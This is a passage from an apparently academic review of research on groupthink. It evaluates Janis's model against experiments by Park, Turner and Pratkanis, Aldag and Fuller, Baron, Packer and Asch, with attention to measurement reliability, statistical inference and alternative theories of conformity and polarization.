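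In 1991, Kroon, 't Hart and van Kreveld tested whether accountability could protect against groupthink. Students played prison administrators dealing with a riot, and some groups were told they would have to answer for their decision. Those groups found it harder to agree and chose less risky options. A 1992 follow-up with 44 groups found similar effects on discussion among men but not among women, so it is hard to say how widely the protection applies.

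### Park's test of the whole model

Each of these experiments tested only part of the model. Park (2000), in *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables of the groupthink model*, set out to measure all 24 variables at once. He put 256 students into 64 groups of four. Rajakumar writes that the task was based on a *Wall Street Journal* story about executives at a nuclear energy company, and that each role had information the others lacked. The groups had 50 minutes and could win money for a good performance. Park's team videotaped the discussions, coded their content, and combined the results with questionnaires.

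Park tested 23 individual relationships and confirmed Janis's prediction in two. If none of the 23 relationships existed, tests at the 5% level would still produce an expected 23 × 0.05 = 1.15 false confirmations, and two or more would turn up about a third of the time. If the tests were two-sided, only half of the false positives would be in the direction Janis predicted. The expected number would then be about 0.6, and two or more would still appear in roughly one study in nine.

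Two confirmations are therefore at most weak evidence for the model. They are also only weak evidence against it, because with 64 groups a real but modest correlation will often fail to reach significance, especially when measurement is poor.

According to Aldag, seven of the other 21 relationships were significant in the direction opposite to Janis's prediction. On the same assumptions, chance would produce seven or more reversals in fewer than one study in ten thousand. Small samples and noisy questionnaires can hide a real effect, but they do not usually turn a positive relationship into a significant negative one, let alone seven times. The reversals are also consistent with those that Leana, and Moorhead and Montanari, found on cohesion and self-censorship.

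The odds are less extreme than that calculation suggests, because it treats the 23 tests as independent when all of them used the same 64 groups. If those groups were unusual, or if one questionnaire scale worked backwards, several reversals could come from a single cause. Estimating the effects of overlapping variables together can also reverse the sign of an effect. The count of seven comes from Aldag, a critic of the theory for decades. Park's abstract reports only the two confirmations and describes the predictions as "only partially correct".

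Other accounts of the study are more favorable. Rajakumar names seven factors with significant relationships, including cohesion, leadership and lack of procedure, but does not mention any reversals. Rose says Park found support for 10 of the 24 variables, but his breakdown by stage adds up to 12. The accounts may differ partly because the writers counted different things, since a variable can have a significant effect in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

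Rajakumar also reports that Park found support for the order of the causal chain. The antecedents as a set had their strongest effects on the symptoms, the symptoms on the defects, and the defects on the quality of the decision. The antecedents also affected the defects directly, which the model does not predict. Support for the chain can be consistent with only two confirmations in 23, because an analysis of how much a whole set of variables explains may count an effect in the wrong direction as much as one in the right direction. The chain could therefore have statistical support even if many of its individual links ran contrary to Janis's account.

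### What the questionnaires measured

Some of the confusion comes from how researchers measure groupthink. An observer can hear one member pressure another, but most symptoms, such as an illusion of invulnerability or an unspoken doubt, are private, so researchers ask the members about them.

Richardson used the Groupthink Index, a commercial questionnaire for management training with five items for each of the eight symptoms. The five items on a symptom such as self-censorship are meant to measure one thing, so a person who scores high on one should tend to score high on the others. Alpha, a common measure of reliability, estimates how well the items agree, from about 0 for items with nothing in common to 1 for perfect agreement. Researchers often look for at least .70. Esser reports that alpha just reached .70 for the whole index but ranged from .02 to .46 for individual symptoms. At .02,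 the five answers were almost unrelated, so their average does not measure the symptom.

Unreliable scales weaken every correlation that involves them. The standard approximation is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

If a symptom and bad decisions truly correlate at .50 and a researcher measures the decisions perfectly, a reliability of .46 for the symptom lowers the expected correlation to .34. A reliability of .02 lowers it to .07, which a study of a few dozen groups would almost certainly miss. An experiment that uses such a scale can therefore fail to find a relationship even if one exists. But in this formula, low reliability only shrinks a correlation towards zero and never changes its sign, which is another reason to doubt that bad measurement explains the reversals.

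Moorhead and Montanari's own questionnaire was more reliable, with reliabilities from .55 to .77, but only after they merged the eight symptoms into four factors because the answers did not fall into eight separate groups. Esser analysed Richardson's data in the same way and found three factors, which did not match Moorhead and Montanari's four. He leaves open whether the questionnaires are bad or Janis's list separates things that go together in practice. He also criticises the wording of many items, which ask a member to judge the rest of the group even though that member, like an outside observer, cannot see what the others privately think. He would rather ask each person only about themselves and add up the answers.

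Flowers, Fodor and Smith, and Leana all counted the facts that members failed to mention, a measure that doesn't rely on questionnaires, and all three found significant effects on it. It is an imperfect measure of self-censorship, since a member might think a fact unimportant or run out of time. Some of the decision tasks are also limited. In the burning-ship task, the group only ranks a list that the experimenter supplies, so the task can hardly test whether groups survey too few alternatives.

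### Student groups and real stakes

The main weakness of these experiments as tests of Janis's whole theory is that most groups were formed for the experiment and had little to lose. Rose quotes Park's admission that his groups' decisions had "no real consequence". Park defended his use of ad hoc groups by noting that many real decision-making groups are also ad hoc. That defence makes sense for a study of groups in general, but less so for a test of Janis's theory, because Janis was not writing about strangers with nothing at stake.

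Defenders of the theory can therefore discount many of the experiments that failed to support it, but they must also discount some that seemed to succeed. If a 30-minute discussion between students lacks the strong bonds and stress needed for groupthink, Flowers's closed leaders did not produce it either. She found that a group offers fewer ideas when its leader announces a preference and discourages debate, and this effect seems to need neither strong bonds nor a crisis. The finding is useful, and probably more general than Janis's theory, but it doesn't confirm the theory's account of why members go along.

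The reversals on cohesion are harder to discount in this way, because low stakes don't obviously explain why friendly groups would speak more freely than strangers. High stakes might still change the result, since a member with a career to protect could hold back among colleagues where a student would not among classmates. No experiment described here combined high stakes, long-established groups and a leader whose behaviour the researchers controlled.

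Researchers might be able to test Janis's antecedents in nuclear control rooms. *An Explorative Study of Nuclear Operators’ Perception of Groupthink* (2024) grew out of research at the Halden Man-Machine Laboratory, where researchers had seen signs of groupthink that sometimes hurt performance. It covers only operators' perceptions and does not vary any of the antecedents. But a laboratory of this kind could give many professional crews the same simulated emergency, tell some shift supervisors to announce a diagnosis at once and others to wait, and count the warnings that nobody mentions.

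## Does the evidence refute groupthink or only Janis's full model?

When an experiment fails to produce groupthink, either the theory is wrong or the experiment was a poor test of it. Turner and Pratkanis borrowed the term "disconfirmation dilemma" for this problem when they introduced a 1998 journal issue marking the theory's 25th anniversary. The contributors worked from the same evidence, but some wanted to drop the model, others to rebuild it, and others to keep it and find new uses for it. They disagreed so widely partly because they had no agreed standard for what counts as a case of groupthink.

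### Strong and weak readings

In *Beyond Fiasco*, the management scholars Aldag and Fuller (1993) distinguished a strong and a weak reading of the theory. On the strong reading, the symptoms of groupthink appear together because they share the same causes, and each stage leads to the next until the group decides badly. On the weak reading, a group may show only some of the symptoms, and the stages may not follow that order. Aldag and Fuller noted that writers sometimes turn to the weak reading after their results fail to match the full model.

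They hold Janis to the strong reading, and his own 1989 standard for diagnosing groupthink supports them. By that standard the evidence was poor, since they knew of no study that had tested the whole model and none whose results all agreed with it. Park's later attempt to measure all the variables at once did not improve the record.

Janis's own cases hardly meet the standard either. Aldag and Fuller went back to McCauley's eight decisions and set aside cohesion and external threat, which every group had. That left six possible antecedents for each of the six groupthink decisions, or 36 in all, and McCauley found 21. Watergate had all six, while the other five decisions had 15 of a possible 30.

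Esser and Lindoerfer's study of the Challenger launch was closer to the weak reading. They found no statements in the official report about how cohesive the decision-makers were, and none about some of the symptoms, but they counted the statements they did find as instances of groupthink. They also took the rising share of these statements in the last 24 hours before the launch as a sign of poor decision-making. Aldag and Fuller objected that the rise might only show a group settling on an answer, as any group has to do before a deadline.

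Neither reading is a fair test, as some invented figures show. Suppose a group has all eight symptoms, and a historian has an 80% chance of spotting each one in the records, independently of the others. The historian will find all eight only 17% of the time and at least seven about half the time, so the strong reading would reject many true cases. Now suppose that ordinary groups that decide well show each symptom 30% of the time, again independently. A researcher who requires only two symptoms would wrongly find groupthink in about three-quarters of them. A better test is whether the symptoms occur together more often than chance would predict, and more often in groups that decide badly. Aldag and Fuller add that self-censorship and mindguards are better signs of something unusual than confidence in the decision or pressure for consensus, which most groups show, sometimes with good results.

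### Four meanings of the word

Aldag lists four meanings people have given "groupthink", which he and Fuller first collected in the 1990s. Much of the disagreement over the evidence comes from people using the word for different claims.

Many people use "groupthink" to mean only that a group sought agreement too eagerly. Groupthink in this sense certainly happens, but Janis did not discover it. In 1932 Richard Schanck wrote about pluralistic ignorance, in which each member who dislikes the favoured plan keeps quiet because they believe nobody else dislikes it. Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s showed how strongly a group can press people to conform, even against obvious facts. Aldag does not object to this usage as long as nobody takes evidence of eager agreement as proof of Janis's whole model, which also makes claims about cohesion, stress and leadership.

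Janis himself meant the complete sequence from antecedents to a bad decision. Researchers can test that, and the tests have mostly gone against him.

Other people use "groupthink" to mean a set of bad habits that very cohesive groups develop. Researchers can test this too, by checking whether the habits occur together and whether cohesive groups have more of them. Aldag writes that no evidence supports either claim. That is slightly too strong, because Mullen and colleagues' meta-analysis hints that mutual liking does harm, though the laboratory results on self-censorship point the other way.

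The last meaning covers whatever a group did before a bad outcome, so every bad group decision qualifies and no evidence could count against it. An experiment by Guzzo and colleagues (1986), cited by Aldag and Fuller, helps explain why people slip into this usage easily. Participants who were told that a group had performed poorly were more likely to report faults in how it had worked, such as an unwillingness to listen to other members' views.

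The evidence therefore counts against Janis's sequence and, less strongly, against the cohesive bundle, but the older finding about eager agreement still holds. Someone who says a committee fell into groupthink may be right about that committee, even though Janis's theory has failed most of its tests.

### Groups protecting their image

Turner and Pratkanis tried to repair the theory by changing its account of members' motives. Janis thought members sought agreement to support one another under stress. In 1992, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues proposed in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* that members are protecting a shared positive image of their group. People who see themselves as members of a group draw some self-esteem from it and want to think well of it. When something threatens that good opinion, they defend it, sometimes in ways that resemble Janis's symptoms. Playing up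 the group's strengths can look like an illusion of invulnerability, and disparaging outsiders can look like stereotyping. On this view, which they call social identity maintenance, groupthink needs both a shared identity and a threat to it.

Their first experiment used 180 students in 60 groups of three. To create cohesion, they gave some groups name tags with a team name, such as Barracuda or Rattler, and had them spend five minutes listing what they had in common. The other groups listed their differences. To create threat, they set up a camera for some groups and said they would use tapes of badly functioning groups for training on campus and in companies. They told the remaining groups only that the case was a pilot.

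Every group then worked on the same problem. A team assembling car instrument panels has fallen behind because work piles up at the station of an ageing worker called Joe. Coders scored each solution from 1 to 7. Hiring extra workers scored 1, because the case materials said there were none to hire. Removing Joe, the answer groups tend to drift towards, scored 3, and promoting him scored 4. Rotating the workers every hour, so that nothing piles up, scored 7. The experiment relied on the pull of the obvious answer, removing Joe, instead of a leader with a favourite plan.

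| Average quality of the solution | No threat | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Listed their differences | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| Shared a name and listed similarities | 3.40 | 2.39 |

Threat went with better decisions in groups that had listed their differences and worse ones in groups with a shared name. This interaction was significant (p < .01), and it would explain why earlier researchers, who rarely threatened a group's reputation, found so little effect of cohesion. But the fall in decision quality from 3.40 to 2.39 in the shared-name groups was not significant when tested separately, and groups with neither cohesion nor threat did as badly as the supposed groupthink groups, which had both. Janis had suggested that groups with neither bargain for advantage, and Turner and colleagues offered no further explanation. They also had no control groups that started work without a cohesion manipulation,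 so the low-cohesion groups may have done worse because they spent five minutes on their differences.

In the first experiment, members with name tags did not rate their groups as more cohesive than the others did, so Turner and colleagues repeated the procedure with 72 students and added two established scales of cohesion. Groups with a shared name reported more cohesion on those scales, but the original questions again showed no difference.

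The third experiment tested the new explanation, self-handicapping, more directly. People who self-handicap fear failure and arrange an excuse for it in advance, even if the excuse makes them do worse. Giving them a ready-made excuse should remove the need to create one. All 123 students worked in cohesive groups of three. Some groups faced no threat. Others faced the camera as before, with a promise that the researchers would black out their faces, so that the threat fell more on the group than on any one person. The rest faced the same threat while background music played, which the researchers described as distracting and harmful to performance. A sign beside these groups told anyone who might watch the tape about the music. In an earlier trial with 40 groups, the music alone had made no difference.

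Unthreatened groups averaged 3.66, threatened groups 2.17, and threatened groups with an excuse 3.68. Threatened groups felt about as threatened with the excuse (15.4) as without it (14.7), compared with 11.2 for unthreatened groups, so stress alone is a poor explanation for the bad decisions. The result fits the idea that members were protecting the group's reputation, and no other groupthink experiment described so far isolates a motive as clearly.

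Some features of the results limit what we can conclude from them. Even the best groups averaged less than the score for promoting Joe, so the comparison is between mediocre solutions and poor ones. No set of groups in the first experiment rated its tension, apprehension and stress above 2.5 on average on a seven-point scale, so they were under far less stress than Kennedy's cabinet. The researchers inferred self-protection from the scores because none of their measures detected it directly. Threatened groups without an excuse took about 26 minutes, compared with 20 for unthreatened ones, so they were not obviously holding back effort.

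The symptoms gave the least support. In the first experiment, members of cohesive groups felt more comfortable raising objections, and threatened groups were, if anything, less annoyed by dissenters. In the third, no symptom differed between the conditions. Turner and colleagues had foreseen this. Janis had described how the advisers on Vietnam let doubters raise harmless objections, which allowed the rest to think of themselves as tolerant. A group protecting its image might likewise deny its faults or fail to notice them. That is plausible, but it means that a questionnaire showing no symptoms cannot count against the account.

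Of the ten possible pairs among the five symptoms they measured, only one was significantly positively correlated in either experiment. In both experiments, groups that were more confident in their solution also had a stronger sense that everyone agreed, but this would probably be true of any group that liked its answer. In the first experiment, groups that perceived more agreement were less annoyed with dissenters, perhaps because they had few of them. By his 1989 standard, then, Janis could not have diagnosed groupthink in these groups, even though they provide the clearest laboratory evidence that cohesion and threat together harm decisions.

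The account leads to different practical advice from Janis's. He recommended calling in outside experts, appointing a devil's advocate and holding a "second-chance" meeting to reconsider the choice. Turner and colleagues warn that such measures may increase the threat to a group's image and so make the problem worse. Turner and Pratkanis (1994), in *Social Identity Maintenance Prescriptions for Preventing Groupthink*, advise both easing the pressure to protect the group's identity and stimulating intellectual conflict. They returned to the account in the anniversary issue with *A Social Identity Maintenance Model of Groupthink* (1998). *Preventing Groupthink Risk through Deliberative Discussion* (2014) reports an experiment that varied threat and gave some three-person groups strategies for careful discussion, and presents it as further support. All of these tests come from one circle of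 researchers, so an independent replication of the excuse result would be more informative than another experiment by the same team.

### A model that does not assume failure

Aldag and Fuller thought the problem went beyond the choice of motive. Janis had studied fiascoes to find sources of error, and they objected that a football team's performance involves more than avoiding fumbles. Their general group problem-solving model keeps nearly all of his variables but rewords them so that none is bad by definition. For example, "too few alternatives" becomes the number of alternatives, so researchers can test whether having more helps.

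| Part of the model | Taken from Janis, reworded | Examples of what they added |
|---|---|---|
| Antecedents | Cohesion, homogeneity, insulation, leader impartiality, external stress | Leader's power, type of task, stage of the group's development, members' political motives |
| Emergent group characteristics | The eight symptoms, as perceptions (such as how united members seem) and processes (such as treatment of dissenters) | None |
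| Decision process | The defects, sorted into identifying the problem, generating alternatives, and evaluating and choosing | Quality of the alternatives, the group's decision rule, timing of convergence |
| Outcomes | Quality of the decision | Whether people accept and carry out the decision, satisfaction, future use of the group |

The additions change how an observer would interpret the same meeting. Every group must converge to choose, so the model separates convergence from converging too early. A dissenter has reason to speak when the group needs consensus, because one member can block the decision, but under majority rule a silent member may just know that the vote is lost. An adviser may also keep quiet to win promotion, which Janis would count as self-censorship and Aldag and Fuller would treat as political behaviour that could be rational for that adviser. They also question whether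 an illusion of well-being is harmful, citing 1988 research that found positive illusions may help people cope with setbacks and threats.

Groups also meet for reasons other than finding the best answer. A manager who already knows what to do may call a meeting so that the staff will accept the plan and carry it out. That meeting would look like a failure by Janis's list of defects, since nobody surveyed the alternatives properly, but it may have done what the manager wanted.

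Aldag and Fuller's general model accommodates more cases than Janis's because it rules out fewer. By a count of its diagram, it has 52 variables, 20 of them antecedents. Linking each antecedent to each of the eight emergent characteristics gives 160 possible relationships, and Aldag and Fuller do not specify a direction for them. Park's seven reversed results count against Janis's model but fit the general model, which would also have fitted seven results in the direction Janis predicted. The general model works better as a list of things to measure than as a testable theory.

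Aldag and Fuller acknowledged that their model was primarily descriptive and gave little guidance on which elements matter most, and they expected that different outcomes might need separate models. In 1993 they thought it premature to abandon Janis's model, which remained the most conspicuous source of advice for groups in a crisis. The identity account is more open to refutation, and in that respect better science. If the groups with the distracting music had done as badly as the others, the result would have counted against it.

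### The case for keeping the theory

Defenders of groupthink now base much of their case on the questions it raised. Esser concluded in 1998 that research on the theory had "considerable heuristic value" because it had produced a growing body of studies and new ideas, though he admitted that most of those ideas were untested. Aldag and Fuller had made a similar point five years earlier. They compared Janis's model with Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs and Jean Piaget's stages of children's thinking. All three were precise models built from small samples, and they prompted research that later challenged them. Aldag and Fuller thought Janis's model had encouraged people to study how groups go wrong and had connected that work to research on stress.

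Aldag and Fuller had become harsher by the anniversary. In *Organizational Tonypandy*, Fuller and Aldag (1998) played devil's advocate and called the experience with groupthink "an unfortunate episode in the history of group problem solving research". In 2022 Aldag still accepted that a flawed theory can be useful, citing Frederick Herzberg's two-factor theory of motivation, which researchers have discredited but which helped start the movement to make jobs more interesting.

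The amount of research on groupthink is a weak argument in the theory's defence. Esser himself contrasts the hundreds of publications that cite the theory with the tens that report a study of it. Aldag suspects that the theory's fame discouraged testing, because readers are unimpressed by results that support it and treat contrary results as heresy. Janis had written that the theory needed controlled experiments, but Aldag and Fuller point out that his 1989 book cited none of the groupthink experiments that others had run.

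The defenders' best example is probably the work on group image. Turner and colleagues started with two conditions from Janis's list, cohesion and threat, and asked what members under those conditions might be trying to protect. They found that the poor decisions disappeared when members had an excuse. Without Janis's theory, they would have had little reason to test cohesion and threat together, although their explanation differs from his.

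## What does Baron's ubiquity model put in its place?

Robert Baron, a social psychologist at the University of Iowa, thought that Janis had described something real but explained it wrongly. In a 2005 chapter called "So Right It's Wrong", he accepted that groups silence doubters, overrate their own side and commit to a plan before examining it properly, but argued that this happens in far more groups than Janis thought, including groups of strangers with little at stake. Rose quotes him as saying that the evidence "has largely failed to support the formulation's more ambitious and controversial predictions."

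Baron was mainly concerned with the antecedents. He argued that a group can show the symptoms without being cohesive, insulated or under stress and, more strongly, that these conditions "often will not even amplify such symptoms". If he is right, making an ordinary committee friendlier, or putting it in a crisis, may not make its discussion any worse. Baron would therefore expect an experiment to find no effect of cohesion, a result that is a problem for Janis.

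### Three conditions

Baron proposed that groupthink symptoms arise when members identify with the group (social identification), can see what the group's view is (salient norms), and doubt their own ability to judge the matter (low self-efficacy). Baron included both social identification and efficacy, although Rose summarises the model as replacing social identification with efficacy.

Social identification means that people regard their group membership as part of who they are. It differs from liking the other members, since a football supporter can identify with thousands of fans he has never met. A common explanation of group pressure used to be that people want approval, which produces compliance. In *Social Influence and Group Identity*, Spears (2021) reviews research on another route, in which people expect members of their own group to see the world as they do and so treat the group's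 opinion as information, which can produce internalization. For example, a still point of light in a dark room appears to move, and people who estimate the movement together drift towards a common answer. Abrams and colleagues found in 1990 that the estimates converged more when participants shared a social identity. Spears also cites his 1998 meta-analysis with Postmes, in which anonymity within a group increased conformity to the group's own norms. Fear of disapproval cannot easily explain that, because nobody can single out an anonymous member for criticism.

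A norm is the view or behaviour that a group seems to treat as right, and it is salient when members have it in mind. It may be an old habit, or it may emerge in the first five minutes of a meeting when two people happen to say the same thing. In a 2007 experiment by Lea and colleagues, which Spears describes, groups of two British and two Dutch people, one man and one woman from each country, discussed various claims. The two nationalities moved further apart over whether British food is bad, and the men and women moved further apart over whether television should show more sport. People followed the norm of whichever identity the topic brought to mind.

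Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can do a particular task. It is narrower than the self-esteem on Janis's list, since a surgeon with high self-esteem may still doubt her ability to judge whether a bridge is safe. People who doubt their judgment are more likely to take the group's view as correct and less likely to think their own objections are worth raising.

A hypothetical committee shows how the conditions work together. Five volunteers who are proud of their village hall meet to discuss a crack in a roof beam. None of them is an engineer. The first two to speak call the crack old and harmless. A third member had thought it was getting wider, but now decides she misremembered. A fourth still thinks it is getting wider but says nothing, because he might be wrong and doesn't want to accuse his colleagues of neglect. The third member has internalized the group's view, while the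 fourth is censoring himself. Nobody is under much stress, the chair has not pushed a solution, and the members need not be close friends.

In a 1998 revision of Janis's theory, Whyte proposed that decision fiascos come from high collective efficacy, a group's strong belief in its own abilities, which makes it less careful and more willing to take risks. This is compatible with Baron's claim about low self-confidence, because Whyte writes about confidence in the group and Baron about members' confidence in themselves. Someone who trusts the committee but distrusts her own judgment has good reason to keep quiet. A researcher who asked members only how confident they felt could mix up the two kinds of confidence and find no effect of either.

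### Group polarization

Baron also drew on group polarization, the tendency of discussion to make like-minded people more extreme in the direction they already favour. If five people rate their support for a new roof from 0 to 10, with 5 as neutral, they might start at 5, 6, 7, 7 and 9, an average of 6.8. Compromise would bring them all near 6.8, but polarization might take them to 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9, an average of 8. Their ratings have also converged, but convergence alone would not have moved the average.

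James Stoner found the effect in 1961, when he asked people to decide how much risk someone should accept in an imagined dilemma. Groups chose riskier options than their members had chosen alone. Researchers first called this the "risky shift", but discussion can also make a cautious group more cautious, as Macmillan's *Group Decision Making* explains.

EBSCO's *Group Polarization* gives the two standard explanations, persuasive arguments and social comparison. According to the first, discussion exposes people to new reasons for the view they already lean towards. Suppose three members each know two arguments for the roof and one against, and all nine arguments are different. Before the meeting, each member knows one more argument for the roof than against it. If they share everything, each then knows six for and three against, a margin of three. If all three had started with the same arguments,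 nobody would have heard a new one, and this explanation would predict no shift.

The other explanation is that people compare themselves with the rest of the group. Many want to hold the favoured view at least as strongly as their companions do, so when they discover that the others lean the same way, they move a little further. This could happen even if members learned one another's ratings but heard no arguments, so researchers can separate the two explanations by giving some people only the ratings and others only the arguments. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis found that both processes contribute and that persuasive arguments tend to have the larger effect. The relative sizes depend partly on how strongly each experimenter set up each process, so his result is stronger evidence that both occur than of how much each matters in a real committee.

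Polarization also occurs on subjects people care about. Sunstein (2009) describes an experiment he ran in 2005 with Reid Hastie and David Schkade. They put about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, into ten small groups with their neighbours to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The Boulder groups generally became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. The opinions members gave anonymously before and after the discussion also shifted, so members were not just being polite to their neighbours.

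This supports Baron's claim that ordinary groups produce extreme agreement without a crisis or a history together. It is weaker evidence that they reason badly, because polarization can be the correct response to what members learn. Suppose three people think a plan has an even chance of working, and then each sees independent evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. Each person's odds are now 7 to 3. If they pool their evidence, the odds become 343 to 27, or about 93%, so the group should be more confident than any member was alone. If all three had read the same newspaper report, they should stay at 70%. Polarization is a fault when members count the same evidence several times, or when they change their views only to keep up with one another.

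A group can polarize and decide badly in the same meeting. Quillette's *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (2019) describes an experiment in which groups of three, meeting in person or online, chose a marketing manager from three candidates. Each member saw only part of the information in the résumés. The groups often became more extreme in their original preferences, and almost none picked the candidate who was clearly best, because members did not share what they knew. The article gives no sign that the groups were close-knit or under threat.

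### Important problems that are also hard

*The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research* (Baron, Vandello and Brunsman, 1996) found that making a decision more important reduces conformity only some of the time, even though importance should make people more careful. Participants looked at a picture of a person and then tried to pick that person out of a line-up. Confederates of the experimenter sometimes gave wrong answers, as in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments. The researchers told some participants that the test mattered and offered them a reward for accuracy, while others believed they were helping with a trial run. Some saw the pictures for long enough to make the task easy, and others saw them only briefly.

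| Share of critical trials on which participants gave the confederates' wrong answer | Low importance | High importance |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 33% | 16% |
| Hard task | 35% | 51% |

Raising the importance of the task halved conformity when the task was easy and increased it by almost half when the task was hard. This is likely because people who badly want to be right rely on the source they trust most, which was their own eyes when they could see the face clearly and the other people when they could not. Baron and colleagues again found an increase on the hard task in a second study.

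The result supports Baron's condition of low self-efficacy, because raising the stakes did harm only where participants had reason to doubt themselves. It also suggests that Janis was right to worry about vital decisions, at least when the problem is hard. But difficulty is only a stand-in for self-efficacy. Each participant also sat with people following a script, so the experiment shows what can lead one person to follow others into an error, but not how a group comes to make the error or whether its members would keep a doubt to themselves during a discussion.

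### Where the two models disagree

Baron's model predicts many of the same failures as Janis's, so a test of it has to use situations in which the predictions differ.

| Change to a group | Prediction from Janis's model | Prediction from Baron's model |
|---|---|---|
| Members become closer friends | More groupthink, if the group also has structural faults or faces a threat | Little change, unless they also identify more with the group |
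| High stakes, easy problem | More groupthink, if the stakes cause stress | Less conformity, because members trust their own answer |
| High stakes, hard problem | More groupthink | More groupthink, if members also identify with the group and can see its view |
| Leader states a preference early | More groupthink | More groupthink, because the group's view becomes obvious |

The laboratory results on cohesion fit Baron's model better. If ordinary groups already show the symptoms, an experimenter who compares friends with strangers will often find little difference, as Flowers did and as Fodor and Smith did. But a lack of difference is weak support. Leana's established groups also withheld fewer facts than strangers, which Baron's model does not obviously predict. A defender of Baron could attribute this to higher self-efficacy, but that explanation comes after the result, and nobody measured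 self-efficacy in those groups.

The evidence on identification fits the model less well. In Turner and colleagues' first experiment, among unthreatened groups, those with a shared name made better decisions than those that had listed their differences. In Choi and Kim's 1999 survey of teams about 30 organisational crises, symptoms linked to group identity, such as a belief in the group's moral superiority, went with less concurrence-seeking and better team performance. Baron can fairly reply that identification does harm only in combination with the other two conditions, but then a test has to vary all three.

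In 2011, Rose classed the ubiquity model as one that researchers had discussed only theoretically, and no published experiment appears to vary all three conditions together. Testing every combination of high and low conditions would require eight kinds of group. With 15 groups of three for each kind, as in Turner and colleagues' first experiment, that would take 360 people. Even that might be too few to show that the conditions do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. The evidence for each condition comes from separate studies, many of which measured conformity rather than the full set of symptoms.

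The missile crisis illustrates how the model might explain a success. Kennedy deliberately stayed away from some meetings and divided his advisers into subgroups, which made it harder for them to work out early what the group, or the president, wanted. The advisers still identified with the administration, and they had plenty of reason to doubt their judgment about a possible nuclear war. Under Baron's model, the discussion could have improved because the salient norm was removed. Janis's model can explain the same improvement by the absence of a directive leader, so the case doesn't support one model over the other.

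### Can a common process explain why some groups fail?

If most groups show the symptoms, the symptoms alone cannot explain why only some groups fail. Suppose 100 committees each choose between two plans, and 70 lean towards the better one before they meet. If discussion always strengthens the initial leaning, the same kind of meeting will leave 70 committees firmly right and 30 firmly wrong. A historian who studied only the 30 would find silenced doubts and early agreement in every one, and might well blame those symptoms for the fiascos.

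On this view, whether a group decides well or badly depends mostly on where it started. That would help explain why investigators find symptoms of groupthink in nearly every disaster they examine. To tell which committees were in danger, an adviser would have to ask what evidence the members had before they met and whether it came from more than one source, because signs of agreement would not distinguish those committees from the rest.

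However, the process does seem to vary between groups. The studies of international crises linked poor handling of information to worse outcomes, and they could not have found that link if every group had the same faults to the same degree.

Baron's model can accommodate this if "ubiquitous" means common rather than constant. Members' identification with the group, the clarity of its norm and members' self-doubt can all vary in degree. The model would then predict worse decisions where all three conditions are strong and the group's first leaning is wrong. But it has no agreed scale for the conditions and no threshold at which they become dangerous. Until researchers supply them, a critic can say that the model explains every result, since almost any group meets all three conditions to some degree.

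Janis allowed for mild groupthink in any cohesive group, so he and Baron disagree less about ordinary committees than the word "ubiquity" suggests. Baron's main change was to argue that a group can go seriously wrong without friendship, isolation or crisis. His model is still more specific than the loose use of "groupthink" for any eager agreement, because it specifies when agreement should be strongest. Much of what it adds comes from research on conformity and identity rather than from Janis.

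### Members who speak up because they care

Strong identification can also make people more willing to object. The normative conflict model, which Packer proposed in *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* (2008), predicts that committed members will challenge a norm if they think it harms the group. Packer distinguished this dissent, which aims to change the norm, from disengagement, in which people ignore the norm because they have distanced themselves from the group. A member who no longer cares about the village hall might notice the crack and stop coming to meetings, while one who still cares has more reason to object.

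In *Loyal Deviance*, Packer and Chasteen (2010) tested the idea in four studies. In the first, strongly identified people who recalled disagreeing with their group said they had done so for the group's sake. In two experiments, members thought about how a norm could harm either their group or themselves. Strong identifiers were willing to dissent after thinking about harm to the group, but not after thinking about harm to themselves. The last study found the same pattern when people gave their opinions in what they believed was an online chat room.

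Packer's *The interactive influence of conscientiousness and openness to experience on dissent* (2010) describes one version of the procedure. Students at Ohio State University read that their campus had a culture of drinking, then rated how much this concerned them, believing that three fellow students would see the rating. The researchers had written the other students' ratings and comments in advance, and all of them were relaxed or enthusiastic about alcohol. Each participant chose one comment and replied to it. About a third of the 33 students expressed disagreement. Identification made no difference in this sample, which did not surprise Packer, because earlier studies had found an effect only among people who thought the norm was harmful. The students most likely to disagree were both open to new experience and conscientious. Packer reasoned that people need both a different opinion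 and the drive to voice it.

His 2009 paper, *Avoiding Groupthink*, also looked at whether people expected support. According to a Japanese summary of the paper (2014), strong identifiers with private concerns voiced them publicly whether or not they expected others to agree. This is a problem for any account in which identification only produces silence. Janis's cohesive group and Baron's strongly identified one both contain people who want the group to do well, and sometimes they can help it by saying it is wrong.

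The chat-room studies were still quite unlike a committee. The participants belonged to a university with tens of thousands of students, they had no decision to make, and they were writing to strangers who could do little to punish them. Criticising campus drinking there is less risky than telling a president that his invasion will fail. Schlesinger was loyal to Kennedy and thought the plan would harm the president, yet he held back in the meetings.

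Self-efficacy may explain why identification sometimes leads to dissent and sometimes to silence. A committed member who is sure the plan is harmful has a reason to speak, while an equally committed member who doubts her own judgment may assume the others know better. Baron's model and Packer's could then both be right about different members of the same group. A chat-room experiment could test this by giving committed members the same worrying facts and telling half of them they had done badly on a test of judgment. If that half objected less often, the result would support both accounts, but if they objected just as often, low self-efficacy would not be enough to keep a loyal member quiet.

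## Which parts of groupthink are supported by evidence of their own?

Much of the support for Baron's model comes from experiments that were not designed to test Janis's theory. Similar research covers several of the symptoms and defects Janis listed, and can show what triggers each one. A process that depends on loyalty or fear will appear in fewer groups than one that requires only seeing other people's answers.

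Aldag and Fuller point out that groupthink researchers usually assume that members agree because they want to agree and because the group pressures them. Some of the best-supported processes require neither that desire nor that pressure.

### Following a wrong majority

In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956), students judged which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each student answered near the end of a group whose other members, usually seven to nine, were secretly working for the experimenter. On 12 of the 18 trials, the members who answered before the student all announced the same wrong line. The 123 students who faced these majorities erred on 36.8% of those 12 trials, compared with 0.7% for 37 students who judged the lines alone.

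Students varied widely around the average. Twenty-nine never erred, while six erred on all 12 trials. According to the British Psychological Society, a survey by Griggs found that 16 of 20 textbooks mentioned the 75% of students who yielded to the majority at least once, but none mentioned the 95% who defied it at least once.

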